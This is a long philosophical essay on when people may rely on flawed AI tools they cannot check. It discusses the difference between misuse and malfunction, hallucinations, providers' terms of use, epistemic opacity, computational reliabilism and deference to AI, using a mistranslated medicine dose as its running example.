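# Correct use of flawed AI tools, and when to rely on a system one cannot fully check

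## Misuse, malfunction and correct use of a flawed tool

A flawed tool gives wrong or harmful results in some cases even when people use it correctly. Most tools have some flaw of this kind, and it usually does little damage because the user notices the error, as when a kitchen scale shows four kilos for an egg. With some tools, the user cannot tell a wrong result from a right one, so a careful person who has followed every instruction acts on it and does harm. Operators of medical machines and clerks with accounting software had this problem long before AI. AI has made it common, mainly through language models, which developers train to continue text and people use to answer questions and write prose or code.

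This raises two problems. The first is how to describe what went wrong when nobody misused anything, and the second is when a person may reasonably rely on a system they cannot fully check. Checking a result means finding out whether it is right by some means other than the tool, while relying on it means acting as if it were right.

### One wrong dose, four explanations

A traveller falls ill abroad and buys a medicine whose label is in a language she cannot read. She types the label into a translation app, reads the dose on her screen and takes it. The dose is wrong, which could have happened in four ways.

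Suppose a woman uses an app to translate the instructions on a box of medicine, then takes the wrong dose. If she typed in the wrong text, such as a line from the box next to hers, that is misuse, which means using a tool against its instructions or outside the purpose its makers had in mind. If the app didn't do what its specification says, it malfunctioned. For example, its makers might state that it carries numbers over unchanged, but it drops a decimal point and turns 0.5 into 5. If the app worked exactly as its makers built it, but that design mistranslates one dose in 500, including hers, she correctly used a flawed tool. Finally, if the app showed the right dose, "one tablet every eight hours", and she took eight tablets, the app worked and she misread it.

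These cases differ in what would have helped. More care would have prevented the wrong text and the misreading, and a repair would have prevented the lost decimal point. No amount of care with the app would have prevented the mistranslated dose, because she had not been careless.

The lost decimal point and the mistranslated dose are more alike than they look. In both cases, she used a flawed app correctly. Whether the one-in-500 error also counts as a malfunction depends on what the makers promised. It is a malfunction if they promised that every dose would be correct, but not if they promised 99.8 per cent accuracy, because the app then met its specification.

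With an error rate of one in 500, the risk also depends on how many labels are translated. A traveller who translates one label has a 0.2 per cent chance of getting a wrong dose, which she might sensibly accept. An aid worker who translates 347 labels has a just over even chance of getting at least one wrong dose (1 − (499/500)^347). If a million travellers translate one label each, about 2,000 of them get a wrong dose despite using the tool correctly.

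She could have asked a pharmacist instead. She would have relied on the pharmacist's answer just as she relied on the app's, but the pharmacist could also be held to what he told her. Many philosophers prefer to use "trust" in a narrow sense, to mean reliance on someone who can be held to a commitment. It is disputed whether people can trust a tool in this sense or only rely on it.

### The central argument and the instruction to check

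The case of the mistranslated dose generalises into an argument.

1. To use a tool correctly is to follow its instructions, with ordinary competence and for its intended purpose.
2. The instructions lead the user from a result to an action, and whoever wrote them assumed that the result was sound.
3. A flawed tool gives unsound results in some cases, and the user cannot tell those cases from the others.
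4. So in those cases a user who does everything correctly acts on an unsound result.
5. So correct use passes the flaw on, and a person can do harm with a tool without having misused it.

The fact that someone did harm with a tool does not show that they used it wrongly. This conclusion leaves open who is to blame and whether the user was wise to use the tool at all.

The main objection is to the second premise. Providers of AI tools do not assume that the results are sound. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the chatbot ChatGPT, include the sentence "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the chatbot Claude, users agree not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy". OpenAI's *Business Terms* impose the same duty in stronger words on firms that buy access,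 making the customer "solely responsible" for the evaluation. If checking is one of the instructions, then acting on an unchecked answer breaks the instructions and is misuse. The traveller would then have misused the tool, as did the person who typed in the wrong text.

This objection is stronger than it may seem. Providers admit that their systems err, and Anthropic usefully warns that an output may look accurate because it is detailed and specific. Many users can also check outputs as instructed. A lawyer who gets a case citation from a chatbot can look the case up in a few minutes, and one who doesn't has a weak claim to have used the chatbot correctly.

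The traveller cannot follow the instruction to check the app's output. To find out whether "two tablets" is right, she needs somebody who reads the language, and if she had such a person at hand she would not need the app. For her, "use this, but check it" therefore amounts to "do not use this", even though the company giving the instruction offers the product for use.

Some evidence suggests that her position is common. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read and coded the November 2025 consumer terms of six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek) from the standpoint of a consumer in the European Union. All six providers made the user solely responsible for outputs, and none gave guidance on how to meet that responsibility. The researchers conclude that consumers carry duties they "cannot materially fulfil". That conclusion mainly concerns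 duties about forbidden content, such as outputs that infringe copyright, so it applies to accuracy only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because in both cases the provider controls the model and the user is responsible for its outputs.

A defender of the objection can fairly say that some people can obey an ordinary instruction only by not using the product, as with a ladder's weight limit. But the ladder's maker prints the limit on the ladder and does not advertise it to people above the limit. Pandit and colleagues point out that providers market these services both as general-purpose tools and as useful for particular tasks, which leads consumers to expect that the service suits those tasks. Microsoft has described Copilot in conflicting ways. Microsoft (2025) opens its terms by welcoming the user to "your personal AI companion". ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*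 reported in 2026 that the same product's terms described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and warned users not to rely on it for important advice. Taken literally, this would make every office worker who drafts a report with Copilot a misuser. Microsoft has since confirmed that the wording needs updating.

So the objection holds for people who could have checked with reasonable effort but did not. When someone could not have checked, it shows at most that they should have gone without the tool. That is sometimes true, but it depends on whether their reliance was reasonable, and calling it "misuse" assumes it was not, without considering what they knew and what else they could have done.

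The terms also affect how far a consumer can trust the service. OpenAI provides it "as is" and at the user's sole risk, which leaves an American consumer little to hold the company to. European consumers are somewhat better off, because although OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* impose the same duty to evaluate outputs, they also commit the company to "reasonable skill and care" and acknowledge consumers' statutory rights. That commitment covers how OpenAI runs the service but does not guarantee any particular answer.

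### Can software malfunction at all?

The four explanations of the wrong dose assume that an app can malfunction. Some philosophers deny this, and their reasons matter for deciding who is responsible for a bad result.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, begin by separating two ways in which an artefact can go wrong. A dysfunction is a failure to do the job: a particular item performs less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of items of its type. Their example is a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth, which starts the engine on most days and fails on others. A misfunction is a harmful extra. The item does its job and also produces some unwanted effect that it need not produce. A film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer's hands is misfunctioning. So is an oven that cooks well and scorches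 the kitchen floor because the makers left out a heat shield. (Neither notion covers misuse. A telephone that makes a bad doorstop is not a dysfunctional doorstop.)

The word "need" matters here because almost everything has unwanted effects. Petrol cars pollute, for example, but people don't treat exhaust as a fault to be repaired. Floridi and colleagues count an effect as misfunction only if comparable products could do the same job without it, and without extraordinary effort. The scorching oven misfunctions because other ovens don't damage the floor. They add that petrol cars' pollution may come to count as misfunction as clean cars become widely available at similar cost.

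Then they turn to software and argue that it cannot dysfunction. A dysfunctional starter motor works worse than others of the same design from the same factory. A copy of a program is never worse than the other copies, as long as the hardware is sound, because all the copies carry out the same instructions. If a programmer means to write a program that multiplies x by y but mistakenly writes one that adds them, every copy will add correctly. The mistake is the programmer's and lies in the design. They treat harmful side effects the same way. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online included a file with the same name as one that Windows needed in order to start, and several thousand computers would not start up. Every copy of the update had the same flaw, so there was no sound copy to compare them with. They conclude that a program as a whole can at most misfunction in a loose sense,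 by comparison with another possible program that does the same job without the side effect. Even then, they say, the cause is an error of design or specification.

If this is right, then every software failure without a hardware fault traces back to a designer. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) object that the argument depends on two false assumptions: that software is a self-contained unit, and that the engineer who writes it has complete control through it over what the machine does. They argue that modern software is too complex for any technique to reliably locate every fault, and that many parties help create and run it, so its performance can worsen without a hardware failure or design error. In a summary of the paper on their website, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), they add that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why,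 or who could have foreseen it.

The older argument fits the traveller's app well if the app is a small program on her phone that looks words up in a fixed list, because a wrong entry is then wrong on every phone and somebody put it there. But if the app sends her text to a server, where one company's model works with another company's dictionary under settings that a third party changed last week, it may translate the same label correctly on Monday and wrongly on Thursday. Floridi and colleagues answer simpler versions of this problem. When a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) introduces an error, they assign the fault to the compiler, which is software with its own designer. That works when someone can find the component responsible, but De Haas and Houkes seem right that often nobody can do this for large online services.

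The dispute is over whether an app's failure to meet its specification is always someone's mistake. Either way, people can still call such a failure a "malfunction" in everyday speech. Floridi and colleagues would call the lost decimal point a design error and agree that it should not have happened.

### Is a hallucination a malfunction?

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Whether it counts as a malfunction depends first on what one thinks the model's function is.

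If a language model's function is to continue text plausibly, it can hallucinate without malfunctioning. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) take roughly this view in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They argue that false statements follow from the architecture of current models, which favours coherent text and contains nothing that ties the text to the truth, and they deny that hallucination is an "incidental defect". They hold this view partly because they think a model must always continue the text. This seems too strong a reason, since a model can continue with "I don't know". They also note that training penalises refusals, which it could hardly do if models never produced any. Some hallucinations may therefore result from what developers choose to reward.

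If a chatbot's function is to answer questions, which is what the public uses it for, a false answer is a failure. De Haas might be inclined to agree. In a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople, he defends the view that the function we ascribe to software should reflect the effect its designer intended, and presumably no designer intends invented references. Even so, a hallucinating model does not dysfunction in Floridi and colleagues' sense, because it is no worse than other copies of the same model. It resembles another of their examples, a type of ballpoint pen that writes badly on most paper. Each pen performs as well as one can expect of its type, so none is dysfunctional, yet one would be reluctant to say that they work properly.

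Misfunction fits awkwardly too. The overheating camera still took good pictures, whereas a false answer is a fault in the model's main output, so it is hard to see it as a side effect. Setting that aside, there is still the test of avoidability. If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, language models produce hallucinations as unavoidably as petrol engines produce exhaust, and hallucination is not a misfunction until a comparable product can avoid it. But products can also be compared case by case. If one model invents a reference where a rival of similar cost and usefulness finds a real one, the first model misfunctions in that respect. Oddly, this means a model can begin to misfunction when a competitor releases a better one.

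A plainer test of malfunction is whether the tool departs from its specification. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six providers described the specific functions of its service in its terms, and none gave any assurance of accuracy. A false answer from such a service can't depart from a specification, because the provider hasn't given one. The usual hallucination is therefore a flaw in the tool rather than a malfunction, and a user who gets one may well have used the tool correctly. If a provider promised, for instance, that every reference its product gives leads to an existing document, a made-up reference would be a malfunction. A company can thus make malfunction impossible by promising nothing, which is a little uncomfortable and a reason not to accept "it didn't malfunction" as an excuse.

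### Whose fault it is, according to the public

Outside philosophy, the argument is mostly about blame. In July 2025 an economist who had co-written a study of invented references reported a reader's objection that it had tested only a weak model. Based on responses like this, Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* predicted, somewhat ruefully, that people will come to blame hallucinations on the user. They will say the user should have picked a better model, written a better prompt (the text given to the model), or known not to use the model for that task, just as one should know not to drill a hole with a flat-head screwdriver.

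In *Git Gud* (gamers' slang for "get good"), Timothy Burke complains that whenever a new product disappoints, its designers and devotees use the old trick of blaming users for doing it wrong. He is criticizing a *New York Times* piece by the consultant Keith Ferrazzi, who, by Burke's hostile account, sorts disappointed managers into types such as the "vague requester" and asks them to reform.

Both sides are partly right. A vague or garbled prompt is close to typing in the wrong text, and a user who can fix it should. The other two charges of misuse are weaker. A person who follows a product's instructions isn't misusing it just because a better product exists. The comparison with using a screwdriver to drill a hole is misleading, because the screwdriver obviously fails, while an invented reference looks like any other reference. Users therefore have to learn from another source that the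 task is unsuitable. Many had by 2025, but a general warning that outputs may be inaccurate still doesn't tell anyone which tasks to avoid.

Axbom makes a different comparison, to a calculator, in a short post against the argument that humans make mistakes too. He uses a calculator because he wants the right answer every time, and he would not put up with one that was occasionally wildly wrong and gave no sign of its confidence. He also objects to the word "mistake", because an AI system operates according to its programming, and humans did the programming. Here he agrees with those who deny that hallucination is a malfunction, though he uses the point to hold the makers responsible. The calculator comparison sets a standard that the product was never going to meet, and Axbom concedes in passing that he doesn't ask his calculator for poems. Calculating hardware has not always met that standard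 either. In 1994, owners of a widely sold processor learned that it got certain divisions wrong. But Axbom's comparison does bring out a real problem. People stop checking a calculator because it has proved reliable, and a chatbot presents its answers in much the same finished form without having proved as reliable.

### Why users cannot check

People may be unable to check a system for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The traveller lacks expertise because she can't read the language, but millions of people can, and any of them could check the dose for her. Other users lack access. An engineer might have the skill to examine a translation model and find out why it gets doses wrong, but OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid users to reverse engineer their services, except where the law overrides the ban. Pandit and colleagues found similar prohibitions in the terms of every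 provider they studied except Google. Providers could remedy this by opening their systems to outside examiners.

Lack of time is a more common obstacle. A nurse on a busy ward may have a reference book and know enough to check each of forty translated labels, but still not finish before the patients need their medicine. Her employer could give her fewer labels or have somebody check a sample.

The hardest case is a process too complex for anyone to follow, which philosophers call epistemically opaque. The problem is older than AI. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, argue that no method can show, for software in general, that it is correct in all the cases that matter. More staff or better access would not remove this obstacle.

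People can sometimes check a result without being able to follow how the system reached it, though the two are easy to confuse. A pharmacist who knows nothing about language models can read the label and say that the dose is wrong. She needs an independent check, meaning one that does not tend to fail in the same cases as the tool. Asking the app a second time is a weak check, and a rival app trained on the same texts may be little better, because it may misread the same rare abbreviation.

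### Godin's rule and the cases it leaves open

In *Trusting AI*, a 2025 post on Seth's Blog, the marketing writer Seth Godin proposed a rule of thumb that it makes sense to act on an AI system's output if you can check the work before you depend on it, or if you can undo a mistake without much trouble or expense. Asking a chatbot to choose a good-value bottle from a photographed wine list and explain its choice meets both conditions. Letting it invest your retirement savings unsupervised meets neither, because you learn of the error too late. Godin does not ask for perfection, and says that people who did would never leave the house.

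The rule is sensible, and users can follow it without understanding the tool. It is also better than the providers' blanket instruction to check everything, because it lets users rely on unchecked output when the result matters little. Godin himself identifies its main weakness, which is that people don't keep to it. After a run of good results, they verify less often and move on to tasks that fail both tests.

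A mistake is recoverable only if somebody notices it, and a mistranslated contract clause can go unnoticed for years. Checking the output may take more work than the tool saves, so a task may pass the test in principle even though nobody ever checks the result. An error that each user can easily correct may still be serious if a million users encounter it and a few thousand fail to correct it.

People sometimes have to face tasks that fail both tests. Suppose the traveller's child has a high fever at two in the morning, when the pharmacy is shut. She can't verify the dose the app gives, and the child may not recover from a serious overdose. Leaving the fever untreated also has risks, so going without the app is not a safe default. Her decision depends on how often the app gets doses wrong, how bad a wrong dose would be and how long she can wait. The figure of one in 500 would help her a good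 deal, but the app doesn't show it.

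## What could justify relying on a tool one cannot check

An error rate of one in 500 would help the traveller decide about the dose only if she had reason to believe the figure. She can't follow how the app works, and she can't test it on labels she can't read. Philosophers have looked for what could replace a user's own check, such as an explanation of the result, evidence that the tool is usually right, or a person who is accountable for it. Most of them had in mind scientists, who also depend on computers they can't check, so their arguments need some adapting to fit the traveller's case.

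### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of epistemic opacity in 2009, and *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes it in full. In substance, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all the elements that bear on whether the result is right. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. The app may be less opaque to an engineer than to the traveller, and it may become less opaque to the traveller if she studies it.

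Humphreys contrasted large computations with mathematical proofs, which a mathematician can check line by line. Nobody can check the billions of steps in a large computation that way. He called a process essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. Boge and Paul Grünke later added fundamental opacity, for processes that no one can know in full.

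In 2004 Humphreys attributed the opacity of computer simulations to their speed. If we slowed a simulation down until a person could examine each step, it would become transparent. We can't do without the speed, so he concluded that computational science had to stop insisting on transparency. His diagnosis fits a weather simulation, whose equations scientists wrote and understand, better than it fits deep learning. A deep learning model is a network of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts, example by example, until the outputs are right. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that anyone with the model can read every weight and still be unable to say what the weights mean. Someone who slowed the network down could verify each multiplication and still not know why it classified a husky as a wolf.

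### Seeing inside

A real case involving huskies supports people who demand transparency. An image classifier seemed to separate huskies from wolves well, but it had learned to look for snow in the background. A score on test photos would not have revealed this if the test wolves also stood in snow. A method that highlights which parts of a picture led to the classification reveals it at once. One such method, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates the opaque one for cases close to the one being explained. If an algorithm predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can list "sneeze" and "headache" as counting for the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it, and a doctor can judge whether those are sensible grounds.

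The objection is that an explanation of why a tool produced a result need not be a reason to believe the result. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) argues this using a case from 2016, when the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The network scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. This means that if you draw one photo from each group at random, the network ranks the pair correctly about 95 times in 100. Durán takes it to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the first result was not due to chance.

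If the network were perfectly transparent, we might learn that it had classified a man as a criminal because of the curve of his mouth. Knowing exactly how it produced that output would give us no reason to think he is a criminal. Durán adds that justifying an output by the functions that produced it is circular.

A defender of transparency can reply that seeing the mouth is how we know to reject the verdict. Durán allows for something like this in a footnote, and it seems right. Explanations are good for exposing results that rest on silly grounds, but much less useful for supporting results whose grounds look reasonable. They also need a reader who can tell silly grounds from sensible ones, as the doctor can with flu but the traveller can't with a foreign label.

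A further worry about methods like LIME is that, if the original system stays opaque, nobody can guarantee that the explanation shows how it actually reached its conclusion (Koskinen 2023, *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*). The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes building readable models instead of explaining black boxes, and wrote in 2019 that she had yet to meet a high-stakes application that needed a black box. That may hold for scoring loan applicants on a table of figures, but nobody has built a readable model that translates as well as the opaque ones.

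### Reliable, whatever is inside

People relied on thermometers before anyone could explain them, because thermometers worked. Reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds more generally that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán's version for computers, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm that produced it is reliable. Durán counts an algorithm as reliable if it has a tendency to give mostly true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record so far is not enough.

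Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán lists signs of it, which he calls reliability indicators. An earlier version, which he wrote with Nico Formanek in 2018, named verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. In *Beyond transparency* he sorts a longer list under three headings:

- *Technical performance.* This covers how the developers collected and curated the data, how they tested the algorithm on data unlike its training data, how they handle errors, and whether the techniques they used have worked elsewhere. For a system that predicts the course of a disease, it includes comparing predictions with the records of earlier patients.
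- *Computer-based scientific practice.* Here the issue is whether the algorithm draws on what the field knows: its concepts, theories and causal models, and the judgement of its experts, including experts who can't program.
- *Social construction of reliability.* Communities debate an algorithm's outputs, try to replicate them, and settle which errors they will tolerate.

Wu and Zhang's network performs well technically but does badly on the other criteria, because it has no connection to anything criminologists know. Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that drew on accepted knowledge of genes, diseases and drugs. In 2020 it searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for Covid-19. Other researchers still pointed out that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and its proponents accepted limits on when to rely on the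 recommendation. Durán also stresses that a system can be reliable in some settings and not in others. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

Durán calls his theory externalist, but he uses the word in two senses, and the difference matters to users. In most epistemology, it means that what justifies a belief can lie outside the believer's awareness. In that sense, if two travellers use apps that look identical but only one app is reliable, only the traveller using that app is justified, although neither could tell you which of them it is. Durán also uses the word to mean "external to the algorithm". In this second sense, somebody has to identify tests and debates outside the software, and doing so provides the justification. His formal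 definition fits the first sense, but most of his examples fit the second, which is more useful to anybody deciding what to do.

Humphreys, who had himself come to accept a form of reliabilism, raised an objection in 2020 about errors that are rare but terrible. Suppose a face-matching program has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then identifies an innocent person as one. The error barely changes the program's average, yet Humphreys thought it could be enough to stop us calling the program reliable. Durán gives the real example of the rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself in 1996, about 37 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software failed while converting a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one, because the value was too large for 16 bits. The module had been reused from Ariane 4, where the value had always fitted.

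Durán answers that such errors happen where a reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Nobody had properly verified the old module against the new rocket's flight path, so the claim that it was reliable there was already weak before the launch. This answer fits the Ariane case, but it is a little too easy as a general defence, because after any disaster one can find an indicator that should have been better, and a user needs to know beforehand which indicators are inadequate. "True most of the time" is also a poor standard for medicine, since an app that gets 60 labels in 100 right meets it. A person about to swallow a tablet needs to know the rate of dangerous errors, which an average over all errors can hide.

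### Can anyone know the error rate?

Symons and Horner argue in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* that we can't measure how often software goes wrong, except in the smallest programs. Their argument challenges what looks like reliabilism's safest assumption, that such measurement is possible.

Statistical inference draws conclusions about a whole population from a sample. This works only if the errors in the population follow some probability distribution. Symons and Horner say that nobody can know this about a large program, because a finite sample may miss a stretch of code whose errors follow no such distribution. Without statistics, the only known method is to test every path through the program, and there are too many paths to test. Each "if this, do that" doubles the number, so a program of 1,000 lines with one such branch every ten lines has 2^100 paths, or about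 10^30. Testing them all at one per second would take some 10^13 times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner calculate that even a fully automatic tester, limited only by the speed of light over a distance of one metre, would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Large systems have millions of lines. Symons and Horner argue that methods that prove things about a model of the program also face too many paths if they capture all its branching.

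The counting is right, and it shows that ordinary testing cannot prove a large program free of error. Durán's account partly answers the rest of the argument. He treats testing as one of many indicators that together support a provisional judgement, not absolute assurance, so users still have other evidence when one statistical method fails. Knowing that capable people built an app with care gives the traveller reason to think it is probably good, but she still doesn't know whether it gets one label in 50 wrong or one in 5,000.

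For tools like hers, a better answer is to test a random sample, which requires no knowledge of the program's paths. A tester can draw labels at random from those that travellers photograph, have a pharmacist who reads the language mark each translation right or wrong, and estimate the share of wrong ones the way a pollster estimates a vote. The estimate works however the errors are distributed inside the program, because the randomness comes from the draw and not from the software. The sample may still miss a rare kind of error, but the tester can use sampling theory to work out how large the missed share could plausibly be. (The number of error-free tests needed for a given error rate will matter in the case of the Pentium processor.) One serious limit is that the estimate holds only for labels like those in the draw. If next year's travellers go to other countries, or the company changes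 the model, the tester needs a new sample.

Duede concludes that past success alone can't justify belief in a deep learning model's reliability. Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training, which come from the same source as the training data. Several models can score equally well on that test and then behave very differently in the world, and no one yet understands well enough when a model will work on new kinds of cases. Unusual cases are also more common in real data than they would be if the data followed a bell curve. Duede's conclusion seems too strong when the tests sample the cases in which people will use the tool. It seems about right for the usual situation, in which a company reports one impressive score and customers use the product for many different tasks.

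### The layperson and the expert

Nearly everyone who sees a doctor relies on a process they can't follow, and Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, uses this as a model for relying on opaque AI. A patient can't assess the evidence behind a diagnosis, and the doctor couldn't fully explain it without giving the patient something like a medical education. We still think it reasonable for the patient to trust the doctor. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson may have good reason to believe an expert who has carried out an inquiry, even if the layperson hasn't carried it out, couldn't do so, and couldn't judge the evidence it produced.

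Ross adapts his conditions to machines. She considers opaque AI a candidate for a serious task if people and transparent models haven't done the task at the scale needed, transparent models couldn't practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque model well enough in the time available. Even then, she wants the benefits of success to outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. She says her conditions would rule out many systems already in use.

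According to Ross, a patient can reasonably rely on a doctor because of the safeguards around the doctor. Boards license doctors and can revoke those licenses, and when many independently trained experts agree, laypeople have some evidence that the experts are right. She would like equivalents for AI, including several models with different designs and training data whose answers people can compare.

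The comparison is weakest here, as Ross largely admits. Medical licensing earned its standing over a long history in which people could see whether licensed doctors did better than quacks. AI has no such history. Ross suggests, speculatively, that "epochs", or passes through the training data, might stand in for the missing years. This doesn't work, because a system can go through the same data a thousand times without being tested in the real world. Agreement among models is more promising, provided that the models are independent checks.

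### Replace your own judgement, or weigh it?

Even if a tool deserves to be treated as an expert, its user may have opinions of her own, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what she should do with them. One answer is to set them aside and let the tool's verdict replace her own reasons rather than add to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends this view for human authorities, and Lange calls the version for machines AI preemptionism.

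The argument for relying on a tool you cannot check rests on its track record. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a tool answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 60 per cent correctly, and your errors are independent of the tool's. You will disagree on 41 questions in 100, and the tool will be right on 38 of those and you on three. If you always follow the tool, you get 95 right. If you keep your own answer in half of the disagreements, you get 77 or 78.

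Lange has three objections to complete deference, which he thinks are more serious for machines than for people. First, an authority may have overlooked something you know, and a machine's record makes it easy to assume that its verdict accounts for everything. Second, people who defer completely can't escape a corrupt authority, and a machine shows few of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherent argument, that reveal a bad human expert. Third, someone who abandons her own reasons in favor of an unexplained verdict ends up with a belief she can't support. A doctor who does this regularly may also lose the skill to notice when the machine is wrong.

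He proposes that an AI's verdict should count as a weighty reason alongside the user's own. She should defer by default, and withhold or reconsider her deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

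Preemptionists might say that this grants most of their view, since Lange's user defers when none of the conditions holds, and her own reasons then make no difference to what she believes. But the conditions separate the three questions in 100 where you were right from the 38 where you weren't. A radiologist who only has a different impression of a scan should probably follow a better-performing system. If she knows that the patient had a metal plate fitted last month, however, she has a different kind of reason to disagree, because the system saw only the image.

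All this applies only to systems that qualify for the default, and Lange thinks few do. He asks for sustained accuracy in a defined area, continuing checks, and some way for users to find out when one of the four conditions holds. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation come closest to meeting these requirements, while a general chatbot seems far from meeting them.

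### Somebody to hold to it

Ross's patient relies on a person, and Koskinen thinks this is what matters. She starts from a view common among philosophers who study how scientists work together. Modern research is too large for anyone to check all of it, so scientists must trust one another in the narrow sense, in which a colleague who fakes her data betrays you, and not merely rely on one another as they rely on a centrifuge. On this view, scientists may also use instruments they don't understand, because somebody else does understand them, takes responsibility for them, and can be trusted.

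Essentially opaque AI breaks the chain because neither the scientist who uses it nor its developers understand it, so no one can take full and informed responsibility for how it works. Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that other researchers designed in 2018. When the patch is next to almost any object, an image classifier labels the image a toaster. People now know of this weakness, but it still isn't entirely clear why the attack works. In her view, computational reliabilism doesn't help, because it accurately describes what scientists do with such systems but doesn't address who is responsible for the result.

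Ortmann, in *Of opaque oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It is as opaque as any deep network, yet biologists rely on it. Ortmann argues that they are justified if there is compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the given context, and if trustworthy researchers gathered that evidence properly, even if nobody understands how the system works inside. Much of the evidence for AlphaFold2 came from a long-running competition. The organisers gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so the answers could not have been in the system's training data or known to its makers.

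Ortmann seems to have the stronger argument. On this account, we still need trust, but we place it in the people who ran the tests, and they can do their job honestly without understanding the network. Koskinen's picture of older instruments is also historically doubtful. Duede points out that seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know why their lenses magnified, and that alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had heard of pH. It was not foolish to rely on those instruments, even though nobody fully understood them. *Living with Uncertainty*, another reply to Koskinen, argues that developers can be responsible for an opaque system's processing, and that even science done entirely by humans leaves some uncertainty about its conclusions.

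Koskinen could fairly answer that a test covers only a sample of predictions, while a biologist relies on a particular prediction that nobody has tested. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science (2025)* turns this into a trilemma, in which we can't hold together that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that bare predictions aren't knowledge unless they follow from established principles, and that scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. The paper gives up the third claim. Others may prefer to say that an untested prediction is very likely to be right but becomes knowledge only when a laboratory confirms it. For someone deciding whether to act on a prediction, how likely it is to be right matters more than whether it counts as knowledge.

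Duede has a different explanation of why early astronomers were justified in relying on their telescopes. A physical instrument uses a causal regularity that holds whether or not anyone understands it. Under the right conditions, for example, a radioactive particle entering a Geiger counter reliably produces a charge. A simulation has no such direct link to the world, but its builders know which principles they built in and when those principles apply. Experts can have good reasons for their claims. A deep learning model has no such causal link, no known principles, and no reasons to support its output. Duede therefore denies that the grounds for considering instruments or experts reliable apply to it, and he concludes that relying on it requires a new kind of justification. He thinks scientists can be justified in doing so. But if a new kind of justification is needed, users can't simply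 transfer their confidence in thermometers or doctors to these models.

### The driver and her fuel gauge

Every position so far assumes that somebody has evidence about the tool from another source. Many users don't, and an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel shows how bad their situation is. He presented it in his 2000 paper *Reliabilism Leveled* as an argument against reliabilism.

Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no information about its reliability. One morning it reads "full", and she believes that the tank is full. Since a reliable gauge produced her belief, a reliabilist has to say that she knows the tank is full. She also knows, from looking at the gauge, that it reads "full", so she infers that it was right this time. The next day it reads three quarters, and she reasons in the same way. After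 a few months she has a long list of correct readings and no incorrect ones, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Her reasoning has gone badly wrong, because she has never looked in the tank, yet each step seems fine if the first one is. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen showed that the problem arises for any theory that lets a source give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable, not just for reliabilism. For example, you see a table that looks red and conclude that it is red. It follows that it isn't a white table under a red lamp, so you seem to have ruled out that possibility without checking the lighting.

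One response is to require that you know a source is reliable before you can learn anything from it. This is fairly easy to meet for a fuel gauge, because there are other ways to find out what is in a tank. But applied to eyesight, it could leave us knowing nothing, since we could hardly test our eyes without using our senses. Some reliabilists instead argue that Roxanne's method of vetting the gauge is unreliable, because it would approve any gauge.

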